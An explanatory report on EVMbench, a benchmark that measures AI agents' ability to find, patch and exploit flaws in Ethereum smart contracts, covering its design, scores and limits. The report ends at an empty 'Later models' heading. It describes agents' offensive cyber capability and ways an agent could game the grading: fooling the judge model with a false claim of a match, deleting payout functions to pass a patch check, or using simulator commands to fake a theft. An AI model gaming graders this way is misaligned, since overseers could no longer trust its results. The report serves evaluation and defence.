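# EVMbench as a test of AI agents' offensive cyber capability

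## Smart contracts and how AI agents are tested on them

EVMbench is a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can find, repair and exploit serious flaws in smart contracts. Its tasks are fixed and scored automatically. OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, released it on 18 February 2026 with help from OtterSec, a company that audits blockchain code.

### Programs that hold money

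A blockchain is a shared ledger. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy and agree on every change. Bitcoin's ledger mostly records who owns how much. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, also stores programs called smart contracts. The developers' version of *Introduction to smart contracts*, on Ethereum's official website, defines a smart contract as a collection of code and data at a fixed address, with its own balance. No user controls it. People send it transactions that call its functions, and the code runs as written. The usual comparison, which goes back to the computer scientist Nick Szabo, is with a vending machine, which dispenses a snack when someone inserts the right money and presses the right button, without a shopkeeper. The beginners' version gives the example of a contract that holds money for a child until a set date. Larger contracts run exchanges and lending markets.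 According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), such applications hold billions of dollars in user funds.

The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) is the software environment in which these programs run, on Ethereum and on the other blockchains that have adopted it. Its most important property is that it is deterministic. The formula in *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, is

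Y(S, T) = S′

where S is the old state of the whole ledger (every account, balance and stored value), T is a set of new transactions, and S′ is the state that follows. The same S and the same T give the same S′ on every node, which is how thousands of strangers' computers can agree on who owns what.

A smart contract can hold money directly, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it may be able to withdraw the money, whereas a thief who steals passwords from a company's website still has to turn them into money. Anyone can inspect the contract's code and send it a transaction, including one that its developers never imagined. If the code permits a withdrawal, the EVM carries it out without anyone reviewing the request. Once the blockchain has recorded the change, there is "no opportunity for intervention or reversal", according to the *Trillion Dollar Security Project*, a survey of Ethereum's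 weak points that the Ethereum Foundation coordinates.

Developers usually cannot repair a contract after launch. *Smart contract security*, Ethereum's guide for developers, describes two partial workarounds. Developers can have users interact with a proxy contract, which forwards their calls to a second contract that the team can replace. They can also build in an emergency stop, which lets an authorised account freeze the contract's functions. However, approving an upgrade may take longer than a thief needs to steal the funds, an upgrade can introduce a new flaw, and users have to trust whoever controls the emergency stop.

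In 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts. Most of the community agreed to change the ledger to return the money. A minority refused and kept using the unaltered ledger, which survives as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. A lending market that loses its deposits today cannot count on the same remedy.

### How developers check contracts, and what gets through

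Because repair is so hard, most checking happens before launch. In a professional audit, a specialist firm reads the code and reports the flaws it finds, graded by severity. According to *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (2025), an audit costs from $5,000 to over $50,000 and takes from a few days for a simple contract to several months for a complex application.

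An audit contest opens an audit to many reviewers. On Code4rena, which supplied most of EVMbench's tasks, a project puts up a prize pool and publishes its code, and reviewers have one to three weeks to submit flaws. Code4rena's *Competitions* puts the average turnout at more than 100 researchers. A judge decides which submissions are valid and how severe each flaw is, and the platform divides the prize money accordingly. In most cases it then publishes a report and all the submissions. This material is close to ideal for building a test because it includes real code, a list of flaws that experts have argued over, and a sum of money attached to each flaw.

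Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting a flaw instead of exploiting it, continue after launch. *Smart contract security* cites a flaw in Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, that would have let an attacker create unlimited ether. The hacker who found it told the team and received a large payout. Some projects set the reward in proportion to the funds at stake, so that reporting a flaw can pay enough to compete with stealing the funds.

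Flaws still get past audits. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) compared 23,818 published audit findings with 218 thefts from January 2022 to March 2026, which caused total losses of about $7.76 billion. In 105 of the 218 cases, the victim had undergone at least one public audit. Beyer attributes this mostly to scope. An audit covers one version of a defined body of source code. It leaves out the staff who hold the keys, the website customers use to reach the contract, and anything the team adds later. Stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and captured votes accounted for 49.6% of the losses but hardly appear in audit reports.

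Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, looked more closely at scope by reading the victims' audit reports. They collected 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, found earlier public audits for 68 of them, and checked whether the attack went through anything the auditors had examined. It did not in 46 cases, it did or probably did in 20, and they could not tell in the remaining two. For the 20, the closest relevant audit had a median age of 18 months, with a range of 3 to 56 months.

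Neither study shows how much audits help, because both count the projects that attackers hit and not the ones that an audit saved. Beyer and two of the ack3 study's three authors also work for firms that sell audits, which have an obvious interest in blaming hacks on whatever lay outside an audit's scope. If Beyer's figures are roughly right, a test of skill with contract code is relevant to about half of the money stolen in those years, because the rest was stolen through people and their keys. The 20 cases inside scope suggest that serious flaws do survive expert review.

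Beyer cites an evaluation by Chaliasos and colleagues, which found that five older automatic tools would have prevented only a minority of 127 large attacks. One likely reason is that the most common kind of audit finding, at 14.6% of Beyer's sample, is a logic error, in which the code runs as written but permits something its designers did not intend. To find such an error, a reviewer has to work out what the designers intended. Language models can at least attempt this, since they read documentation and comments as well as code.

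### Agents, scaffolds and sandboxes

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, such as a command line, towards a goal. It opens a file, runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else. The software around the model that makes this possible is the scaffold, which passes the model's requests to the tools and feeds the results back. Claude Code is Anthropic's scaffold and Codex CLI is OpenAI's; OpenCode is an open-source alternative. (Some engineers call the same thing a harness.)

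Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. If an OpenAI model in Codex CLI outscores an Anthropic model in Claude Code, the reason may be a better model or a better scaffold, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine which.

Agents also succeed on one run and fail on the next. Anthropic describes two ways to score repeated attempts. If an agent solves a given task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

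- the chance of at least one success in k tries, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- the chance that all k tries succeed, pass^k, is p^k.

With p at 75% and three tries, the chance of at least one success is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is about 42%. The second figure is closer to what matters for a company that relies on an agent to check every release. A thief who can keep trying needs only one success, so a score from single attempts can understate what a patient attacker would achieve. However, assuming that the tries are independent is optimistic, because an agent that lacks the right idea may fail in the same way every time.

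Testing theft on a live blockchain would mean stealing real funds, so researchers use a sandbox, a closed software environment with no internet connection. Inside it they run a private blockchain and deploy the flawed contract with test coins that have no value outside. The agent can query this chain and send it transactions. When the agent has finished, a grading program replays the transactions and checks whether the coins have moved. Because the blockchain is deterministic, the same transactions from the same starting state always give the same result, so no human has to judge whether the attack succeeded.

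The private chain can be clean or a fork. A clean chain holds only the contracts that the task requires, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes this kind. A fork is a copy of a real blockchain at a chosen moment, including the other contracts and balances around the target. It is closer to what a real attacker faces, and harder to work in because the agent has to find out which of the surrounding contracts matter. Even a fork leaves out what other people do during an attack. On a live chain, prices move while an attacker prepares, and the contract's owners may be watching, ready to trigger an emergency stop.

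### Recall, precision and contamination

Testers can easily check a balance, but to mark a written report of flaws they need an answer key, a list of the flaws already known to be in the code. They can then calculate recall, the share of the known flaws that the agent found, and precision, the share of the agent's reported flaws that are real.

Suppose a contract has six known flaws and an agent reports 20, of which only three are real, all of them on the answer key. The agent's recall is 3/6, or 50%, and its precision is 3/20, or 15%. The recall looks respectable, but the low precision means that a human reviewer must work through 17 false alarms to find three real flaws, and reviewers eventually stop reading the reports.

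Recall alone therefore favours an agent that reports everything it can think of. Precision is harder to measure, because the answer key lists only the flaws that the audit found. One of those 17 "false alarms" might be a real flaw that every human reviewer missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot reliably tell the difference, and EVMbench scores agents' reports on recall. Peng and colleagues, whose own tests have the same limitation, infer that agents are probably further from practical use as auditors than their scores suggest. An exploit test largely avoids this problem, because an agent that empties the contract has shown that the flaw was real.

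Contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data, can also make a score misleading. Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, and audit contests publish their answers when they end. A model trained on the report about a contract may repeat its findings without being able to find the flaws independently. By Peng and colleagues' count, about 36 of the 40 code collections in EVMbench come from contests that ended before August 2025, early enough that the results could be in the training data of models released in late 2025 and 2026. This does not show that any model memorised them. The cleanest safeguard is to test a model on flaws that became known only after its release, because its training data must have been gathered earlier.

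### Dual use, capability and risk

The skills that EVMbench measures are useful for both defence and attack, and OpenAI calls cybersecurity "inherently dual-use". With smart contracts, the difference often depends on timing. Developers can fix a flaw that an agent finds a week before launch, but an agent that finds the same flaw a week after launch has found a way to take the deposits, and the developers may be unable to repair the code. An auditor wants to find every serious flaw, whereas one can be enough for a thief, so an agent with mediocre recall could be a poor auditor and still a dangerous attacker.

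A benchmark measures what a model can do in a set task, under conditions that the testers chose. Assessing risk means estimating what harm is likely, which also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards limit its use, and how well the potential victims defend themselves. Two equally skilled models would get the same benchmark score, but the risks would be very different if one stayed on its company's premises and anyone could download the other. OpenAI has a separate policy for this kind of judgement, the Preparedness Framework, which ties ratings of dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require.

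The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review commissioned by the UK government and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap". It says that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it recommends capability evaluations alongside threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) and incident reporting.

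With smart contracts, researchers can measure the gap between vulnerability and exploitation unusually directly, because the blockchain publicly records what attackers did. Beyer cites a 2021 study in which Perez and Livshits looked for signs of attack on 23,327 contracts that six analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Fewer than 2% had ever been exploited, and the money actually at risk was concentrated in a small number of contracts. That 2% is a poor forecast because the study predates capable AI agents. Thieves ignore some flaws partly because exploiting them takes skilled work for a small return. If agents reduce that work, smaller balances become worth stealing.

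## OpenAI's case for testing agents where money is at stake

OpenAI gives its reasons for building EVMbench at the start of its announcement. Set out as steps, the argument runs:

1. Smart contracts "routinely secure $100B+" in crypto assets.
2. AI agents are getting better at reading, writing and running code.
3. It is therefore increasingly important to measure what agents can do in "economically meaningful environments".
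4. It is also important to encourage defenders to use AI to audit and strengthen contracts.

Paradigm's version is shorter and more openly about protecting its own industry. Yukseloglu (2026), in *EVMbench*, starts from the same $100 billion and from how quickly language models are learning to find exploits, and concludes that "we" need "visibility into and influence over" the risks to crypto. Any benchmark offers visibility, but influence is a larger ambition, because a test that AI companies adopt can also affect what they train their models to do.

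The claim that agents are improving is well supported. On EVMbench's exploit tasks, OpenAI's best agent scored more than twice as high as GPT-5, a model about six months older. OpenAI does not define "economically meaningful", so that phrase is harder to assess. It could mean only that the code belongs to an industry with a lot of money in it, which is true here. It could also mean that the score indicates something about how much money an agent could steal. Whether it does depends on what the $100 billion counts and what a simulated theft is worth.

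### What the $100 billion counts

OpenAI cites no source for the figure, but its size matches total value locked, a standard industry statistic. This is the market value of everything users have deposited in decentralised finance (DeFi), the exchanges, lending markets and similar services that run on smart contracts. Portals.fi's *Portals DeFi Weekly* (2026) put it at $96.8 billion two days after EVMbench's release. According to MEXC's *DeFi Total Value Locked Crosses $100 Billion Again* (2026), it passed $100 billion in mid-March for the first time since early February. EconoTimes reported in *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026) that it had fallen to $83.95 billion by 30 October, and warned that token prices can change the total even if nobody deposits or withdraws anything.

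Analysts also disagree about the total at any one moment. Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiability of Total Value Locked (TVL) in Decentralized Finance*, found that estimates for Ethereum alone ranged from about $80 billion to $190 billion at the end of 2024. They also used blockchain data to recalculate the figures for 400 applications, and their results matched the published ones for fewer than half.

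Double counting is one reason total value locked overstates the money deposited. Suppose an investor deposits $1,000 in one application, receives a token representing a claim on that deposit, and deposits the token in a second application. Total value locked rises by $2,000, although only $1,000 has gone in. *Piercing the Veil of TVL* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at the peak of DeFi activity in December 2021, the total was about twice what depositors could have redeemed.

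OpenAI's argument would still hold at $50 billion, which is a lot of money behind code that anyone can attack. A more serious problem is that the money is not in the code that EVMbench tests. Most of the tasks come from audit contests, and Peng and colleagues point out that the flaws found there may never be exploited. Much of the money is in a few large applications. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Drops 1.8% as Weekly Changes Split Across Major Protocols* (2026) reported $22.6 billion in Lido, which pools users' ether to earn the network's rewards, and about $17.6 billion in the lending market Aave. OpenAI itself says that many heavily used contracts "undergo significantly more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit".

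Yukseloglu took a similar view in a podcast interview, Bankless' *AI Now Finds 70% of Smart Contract Exploits* (2026). Simple, old contracts are probably safer. Small applications on less popular blockchains are the most exposed, since their main protection has been that they held too little to be worth robbing. If that is right, the early damage from AI attackers would consist of many small thefts, and $100 billion would be a poor guide to it.

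But large applications are vulnerable too. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading application, by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers. Xiao, Killian and colleagues give this example. In a project for MATS (a research training programme) and Anthropic's fellows programme, they built a rival benchmark, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited.

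### Verifying a theft and putting a price on it

Testing agents on programs that hold money is practical because a theft is easy to confirm, with no false alarms to sift through. Yukseloglu told Bankless that this should also make models better at crypto very quickly, because developers can most easily train a model on tasks where a program can check whether the model succeeded.

Cybench, a well-known test of general hacking skill, is as easy to check as a test on contracts. It consists of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent has to recover a hidden piece of text. But these tasks have no monetary value attached, which gives contracts an unusual advantage.

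The harm from a flaw in ordinary software depends on who uses the software, what the attacker does after getting in, and how much the repair costs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how much guesswork estimating that harm requires. It breaks an attack's risk into factors, chooses a benchmark as an indicator for each, and uses an AI system's score to estimate how far the system would raise the risk. Because no suitable benchmark exists for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), the model extrapolates from hacking tests, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. One of those tests, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), does express agents' impact on real systems in dollars, so researchers have also tried to measure impact in money outside smart contracts.

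The calculation is much more direct for a smart contract. Xiao and colleagues run the agent on a fork of the real blockchain and convert the coins it takes to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the original theft. They argue that measuring the take in dollars can show differences in skill that a success rate does not capture. On one task, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have had equal success rates, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus took $3.5 million because Opus looked for other places where the same flaw applied.

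But the dollar measure has a weakness as a test of skill. In the researchers' own data, the revenue from an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and none of their measures of complexity correlated meaningfully with it. An agent can therefore earn a high score from an easy flaw in a rich contract. The figures also show revenue rather than profit, because the researchers selected contracts they knew to be vulnerable, while a real thief would also have to pay to search sound ones.

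EVMbench does not include this kind of pricing. Its test coins have no market value, and the exploit score is a percentage. The benchmark's only dollar figures are the audit rewards attached to the flaws in detect mode. A reward reflects a contest's prize pool, which may have little to do with the deposits a flaw would have exposed. EVMbench's subject matter is economically meaningful, but its exploit results are no easier to convert into expected losses than those of an ordinary hacking test.

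### How far skill with contracts carries over

EVMbench matters outside the crypto industry mainly if agents' skill with contracts carries over to other software. Xiao and colleagues argue that it does, because attacks on contracts and on traditional software draw on a similar set of core skills: following which parts of a program run and in what order, checking how it behaves at extreme values, and writing code fluently. They conclude that results on contracts give a "concrete lower bound" on the economic impact of agents' wider cyber capabilities.

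The lower bound is sound but modest. If an agent can steal a million dollars from contracts, it could do at least a million dollars of harm with all its skills. This is true whether or not the agent can break into a hospital or a power company, so the bound doesn't show how likely it is that the agent can. Inferring that from contract thefts requires the claim about shared skills to be true.

Yukseloglu told Bankless that when work on the benchmark began, models were good at Python, a general programming language, but bad at Solidity, the main language for EVM contracts. Yukseloglu expected to have to collect training data from the crypto industry, but the models improved with much less of it than expected. This suggests that general coding ability was carrying over to contracts. It doesn't show that skill with contracts carries over to other code, though that is more plausible if both rest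 on the same ability.

Statistics on benchmark scores support the same conclusion. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. A single combination accounted for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores, so a model that beats its rivals on one test tends to beat them on the others.

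That finding concerns rankings, however, and a model can rank well on several tests while its scores vary widely. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of finding and exploiting flaws. The model scored 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym, but on ExploitGym it scored only 25 with a two-hour limit and 35 with six hours. These were the best reported scores on all three tests. Part of the spread must come from differences in the tests' difficulty, but it is enough to show that one cannot infer a model's success rate on one kind of attack from its success rate on another.

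Contracts also differ from most targets in ways that should make them easier for an agent:

- **Source code.** Contract code is generally public, whereas most companies keep theirs private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results from tests in which models analyse source code "do not reliably transfer" to settings where attackers cannot see it.
- **Size.** A contract is a small program next to a browser or an operating system, and an agent can often read all the relevant code.
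- **Access.** Anyone can call a contract's public functions. An intruder in a company's network usually has to gain a first foothold, steal credentials and move from one machine to another before reaching anything valuable.
- **Opposition.** Nobody in EVMbench's sandbox notices the attack or tries to stop it. Corporate networks often have staff and software that do both.

Xiao and colleagues expect the first of these differences to shrink. They write that open-source code may be the first to face constant scrutiny from AI agents, but that proprietary software will follow as agents get better at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They may well be right, but for now a high exploit score is good evidence only that an agent can attack small, open programs when it has time and no opposition. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can break into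 networks, which requires skills that EVMbench doesn't test.

### Tempo and the makers' interests

Some of EVMbench's tasks come from the security audit of Tempo, a blockchain for payments in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies whose value tracks an ordinary currency such as the US dollar). OpenAI says these tasks extend the benchmark into payment code, "where we expect agentic stablecoin payments to grow". Agentic payments are those that AI agents make on people's behalf.

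OpenAI and Paradigm both have ties to the blockchain Tempo, which the announcement does not mention. Paradigm's *Tempo* (2025) says that Paradigm and the payments company Stripe incubated it, and that Tempo's head would continue to lead Paradigm. It lists OpenAI among the companies giving "design input", along with Anthropic, Visa, Deutsche Bank and others. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI was a design partner. According to Fortune (2025), a funding round in October 2025 valued Tempo at $5 billion, although Paradigm and Stripe did not invest in that round.

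Paradigm invests in crypto, and Yukseloglu, a partner there, told Bankless that the firm is "heavily exposed" to smart contracts. Part of the benchmark's purpose was to get AI companies to take crypto seriously. Yukseloglu said that it took Paradigm "pushing a little bit of our weight around" to get the benchmark into the labs, and hoped that they would now compete on it. The stated goal for future versions is to help the labs develop their models' crypto capabilities. This is the "influence" in Paradigm's version of the argument, and it is in tension with a warning about risk, because a model that gets better at working with contracts also gets better at stealing from them. OpenAI has a commercial interest too, since it sells the models that it urges defenders to use.

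These interests probably had little effect on the exploit scores, since a program checks whether the coins have moved. They more likely influenced the choice of subject and how the makers describe its importance. The Tempo tasks also have a scientific advantage, because models have probably had less chance to see the answers in training than with flaws from old audit contests. Yukseloglu says that the benchmark includes tasks from unreleased contracts, and these are probably the Tempo tasks, since Tempo did not go live until 18 March 2026, a month after EVMbench came out.

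OpenAI gives no reasons for expecting agents' payments to grow, but people in the industry do. Weiss (2026), in *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*, describes a hoped-for future in which agents roam the web and pay each other for news articles and datasets, or buy goods from Amazon. Schwartz (2025) reports that crypto's supporters argue blockchains will be essential to this. In the Bankless interview, Yukseloglu reasons that agents will want to move money at the speed of the internet, which the banking system was not built for.

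Agents could also make many payments without smart contracts. The payment protocol that Stripe and Tempo launched in March handles ordinary currency as well as crypto, and Visa wrote the specifications for using it with credit and debit cards. Google's competing scheme also accepts cards. Matt Huang, who co-founded Tempo and is Paradigm's managing partner, told Weiss that agentic payments are "very early". OpenAI's expectation is a forecast that suits both of EVMbench's makers.

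### The call to action

OpenAI describes EVMbench as both a measurement tool and "a call to action". It wants developers and security researchers to make AI-assisted auditing part of their normal work. The call does not extend to new laws or limits on the models. Alongside it, OpenAI offered wider access to its security research agent Aardvark, free scanning for widely used open-source projects, and $10 million in credits for using its models in cyber defence. Paradigm turned the benchmark's software into an auditing agent that developers can try on its website.

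OpenAI argues that attackers will use capable agents, so developers should run such agents on their own code first. This argument is most persuasive before launch, while the code is still easy to fix. OpenAI also wants AI to strengthen contracts already in use, which may be impossible to repair.

A high exploit score makes the call to use agents for auditing more urgent, but it doesn't show that they audit well. Audits need to be thorough, and OpenAI reports that agents in detect mode sometimes stop after finding a single problem. Peng and colleagues recommend an agent scan before launch to check for well-known kinds of flaw, but warn that developers who rely on it alone risk a false sense of security.

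## How EVMbench works and what it found

### From finished audits to test tasks

OpenAI and Paradigm built EVMbench from 40 completed human audits, most of them Code4rena contests. Most of this material dates from 2024 and 2025, according to the security company OpenZeppelin (2026). The Tempo audit supplied several more tasks. At release, the collection held 120 flaws, all high-severity, an average of three per codebase. According to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench*, an article promoting an AI auditing tool, agents have to look only for flaws that could cause someone to lose money.

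Audit reports describe flaws in words, and reviewers often attach a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates the attack. To build tasks that run, OpenAI adapted these programs and the scripts that install the contracts on a blockchain, and wrote its own where none existed. Paradigm's specialists helped check the tasks, and OpenAI had AI agents look through them for mistakes. Each task also comes with a worked solution, which Yukseloglu says is there to verify that the task is solvable. However, OpenZeppelin later argued that four of the Tempo flaws do not work as described.

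### Detect mode

In detect mode, the agent receives a project's code and must write an audit report in one uninterrupted run, without feedback. For each flaw on the answer key, a second model, GPT-5, compares the whole report with the auditors' description and decides whether both describe the same underlying flaw. The agent's detect score is its recall, calculated from these yes-or-no verdicts.

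A model that marks another model's prose can be wrong, or an agent might talk it into a yes. Peng and colleagues tested for both problems, extending a check that OpenAI had used. They altered the correct reports in three ways and gave GPT-5 120 examples of each:

- Where the wording had changed slightly but the report still identified the right flaw, GPT-5 accepted all 120.
- Where the report no longer identified the right flaw, GPT-5 wrongly accepted three.
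- Where a wrong report opened with text claiming that it matched the answer key, GPT-5 wrongly accepted four.

The errors slightly favour the agent. An agent that missed 65 of the 120 flaws would gain one or two undeserved points at the second of those rates. Real reports may be harder to judge than these artificial ones, but the judge is unlikely to be the main source of error in the detect scores.

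The mode also has a score in dollars, the detect award, which adds up the contest rewards for the flaws an agent finds. The rewards for all the flaws total about $218,000, judging by the amounts and percentages that Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report for newer models in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*. Ten flaws account for about 73% of the money, according to *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, a post by Cantina, which sells security services.

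The dollar score therefore depends heavily on a few findings. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detect score at release, finding 45.6% of the flaws, but it missed most of the valuable ones. Its average award of $37,824 was also the highest, according to MEXC's *OpenAI EVMbench Results* (2026), but was only about 17% of the pot. GPT-5.2 came second with $31,623 and Gemini 3 Pro third with $25,112, though finding a single high-award flaw could have reversed that order.

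### Patch mode

In patch mode, the agent edits the contracts to remove the flaw. The grader then checks that the project's original tests still pass, which shows that the contract does its job, and that the tests that carry out the attack now fail. Both conditions are necessary because an agent could stop almost any theft by deleting the function that pays out money, and could pass all the original tests by changing nothing.

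For the patch tasks, OpenAI chose flaws that were exploitable and that an agent could fix without changes that stop the tests from compiling, which left 45 of the 120 flaws at release. Passing the tests is good evidence that a flaw has been fixed, but not proof, because the tests cover only the behaviour and attacks that their writers anticipated.

### Exploit mode

Exploit mode is the part of EVMbench that most directly tests offensive capability. The agent has to drain funds from vulnerable contracts on a clean private blockchain. In the standard setting, nobody tells it what the flaw is, so it has to find a weakness and exploit it.

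After replaying the agent's transactions, the grader runs checks written for that task on the contracts and balances. At release this mode had 16 tasks containing 24 flaws. Each flaw is worth one point, and an agent that takes only part of the target funds earns the corresponding fraction. Because of this partial credit, the overall score is roughly the average share of the available funds taken, with every flaw counting equally. Cantina misdescribes it as a success rate when it writes that the best agent "successfully drains funds 72.2% of the time".

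The sandbox also has to prevent an agent from scoring without solving the task. Cutting off the internet keeps the agent from looking up the published audit report. Blockchain simulators include developer commands that do not exist on a live chain, some of which can change the ledger directly. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* describes a filter between the agent and the chain that blocks these commands and leaves the agent with ordinary transactions. OpenAI also looked for ways to fool the grader in its own exploit environments and tried to close the gaps it found.

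None of this prevents contamination. Some of the benchmark's files contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to keep those files out of training. But as OpenZeppelin points out, the string doesn't keep models from training on the original audit reports, which were already public.

### The scores and their revision

OpenAI tested 14 configurations of eight models. It ran nearly all of them only in their own company's scaffold, except that GPT-5.2 also ran in OpenCode. These were the best results at release:

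| Mode | Flaws covered | Best score | Model | Approximate equivalent in flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 |
| Patch | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex | 19 |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 |

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 31.9% on exploit. GPT-5.2, from December, scored 62.5% without hints, and GPT-5.3-Codex reached 72.2% in February 2026. Most of the improvement came in the four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Yukseloglu recalls that top models could exploit less than 20% of the critical Code4rena flaws when work on the benchmark began, but gives no date or model for that figure.

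OpenAI has since changed the numbers. Its announcement, still dated 18 February, now counts 117 flaws and gives exploit scores of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for GPT-5. It does not mention a revision or give a reason for one. It is odd that one model's score fell while the other's rose, and the arithmetic suggests an explanation. Suppose OpenAI removed one flaw from the exploit set, leaving 23, and kept all the other results:

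- For GPT-5.3-Codex, 72.2% of 24 is 17.33 points and 71.0% of 23 is 16.33. It lost exactly one point.
- For GPT-5, 31.9% of 24 and 33.3% of 23 both come to 7.66 points. It lost nothing.

This would happen if the discarded flaw was one that GPT-5.3-Codex had fully exploited and GPT-5 had not. In that case, the other two missing flaws would have come from outside the exploit set.

The smaller exploit set probably existed by March, about a month after release at most, though the reason for the change is harder to determine. OpenZeppelin's review of 2 March still counted 120 flaws. Peng and colleagues, also writing in March, noted that a second version of the benchmark's paper contained slightly different figures, and they quote some results from both versions. For one experiment, they give scores of 62.5% and 65.2%, which are 15 out of 24 and 15 out of 23.

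OpenAI may have removed the three flaws because of OpenZeppelin's complaint about the Tempo entries, but OpenZeppelin disputed four, and OpenAI has not explained the removal.

The revision hardly affects the finding that GPT-5.3-Codex scored more than twice as high as GPT-5. However, the exploit set had only 24 flaws, so each was worth about 4.2 percentage points, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex is little more than two flaws.

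### Why the exploit score is the highest

The percentages do not establish Cantina's conclusion that agents are better at exploiting contracts than at auditing or repairing them, because each mode covers a different set of flaws. Agents may have scored higher on exploit because the task suits them, or because those 24 flaws were easier than the other 96. The 24 were probably not a representative sample, since each had to permit a theft that a program could verify on a single blockchain, without depending on precise timing. Such flaws may also be more obvious. A fair comparison would need detect and patch scores for the same 24 flaws.

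OpenAI attributes the difference to the tasks themselves. In exploit mode, the goal is explicit, and the agent can keep trying until the funds are gone. In detect mode, agents sometimes stop early. Patching is difficult because the agent has to remove a subtle flaw without breaking anything the contract is supposed to do.

This is plausible, and feedback is probably a large part of the reason. An agent that attempts a theft can check the balance to see whether it worked, while an agent writing a report has no similar way to know how many serious flaws the codebase contains. If OpenAI is right, the advantage would carry over to real attacks, since a thief's goal is just as explicit. A thief can also rehearse on a private copy of the chain before sending anything to the live one.

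### What the hints changed

To test what holds agents back, OpenAI and its partners also gave them hints that revealed part of the answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that these hints raised exploit scores from 63% to 96% and patch scores from 39% to 94%. The benchmark's makers concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck", meaning that agents can usually fix or exploit a flaw once they know about it.

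The patch results support this well. Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on patch when told which mechanism in the contract was broken. Agents usually failed the task without that information.

The exploit results are less clear, because the jump to 96% took two kinds of hint. Peng and colleagues give the steps for GPT-5.2:

| Information given to the agent | Exploit score | Points out of 24 |
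|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 15.0 |
| Which mechanism is broken | 76.4% | 18.3 |
| The same, plus a hint about grading | 95.8% | 23.0 |

Discovery was probably not the only obstacle for GPT-5.2. The mechanism hint raised its score by 3.3 points, which left it almost six points short of a perfect score. The grading hint added another 4.7 points, so more than half of the improvement came after the agent already knew what was wrong with the contract.

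Cantina reports a similar pattern but attributes it to GPT-5.3, with 93.9% on patch and 73.8% on exploit after a mechanism hint. If that attribution is correct, the hint barely raised the exploit score, since GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% without it.

How to interpret this depends on what the grading hints contained. If they mainly clarified what the grader would count as success, such as which funds had to move, then some of the earlier failures came from misunderstanding the test. A real thief would not have that problem, so the unaided scores would understate the agents' skill. If the hints also revealed how the attack was meant to work, then the agents had been struggling with the attack itself, and the makers' conclusion is too strong for exploit mode. Peng and colleagues reject the conclusion for other reasons, after running their own tests on contracts that thieves had attacked.

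On either reading, GPT-5.2 could build working transactions for 23 of the 24 attacks when it had enough information. This matters for misuse because someone who already knows where a contract is weak can give the agent hints, so its score when working alone may understate what it can do with that person's help. For defence, Peng and colleagues similarly recommend that human auditors guide agents instead of leaving them to scan alone.

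### The limits OpenAI admits

OpenAI states that EVMbench "does not represent the full difficulty of real-world smart contract security". It notes that popular contracts receive heavier scrutiny and lists several restrictions on exploit mode, some of which bias the score upward and others downward.

EVMbench's grader replays transactions one after another, so it doesn't test attacks that depend on precise timing. On a live chain, for example, some attackers profit by getting a transaction in just before or after someone else's. The benchmark also supports only one blockchain at a time, so it doesn't test attacks on the connections between chains, where a message or payment accepted on one chain takes effect on another.

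A clean private chain is easier to work in than a fork, and EVMbench simplifies some tasks further. A lending market on Ethereum might rely on a separate exchange for its prices and on several other projects' tokens. EVMbench sometimes replaces these outside contracts with mocks, which are simplified versions written for the test. An attack that works against a mock might fail against the real contract or need more preparation.

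The small size of the exploit set may be the most important limitation for anyone comparing models, though OpenAI does not list it. The set has only 23 or 24 flaws, so solving one or two more or fewer can move a model several places in the ranking.

### Later models

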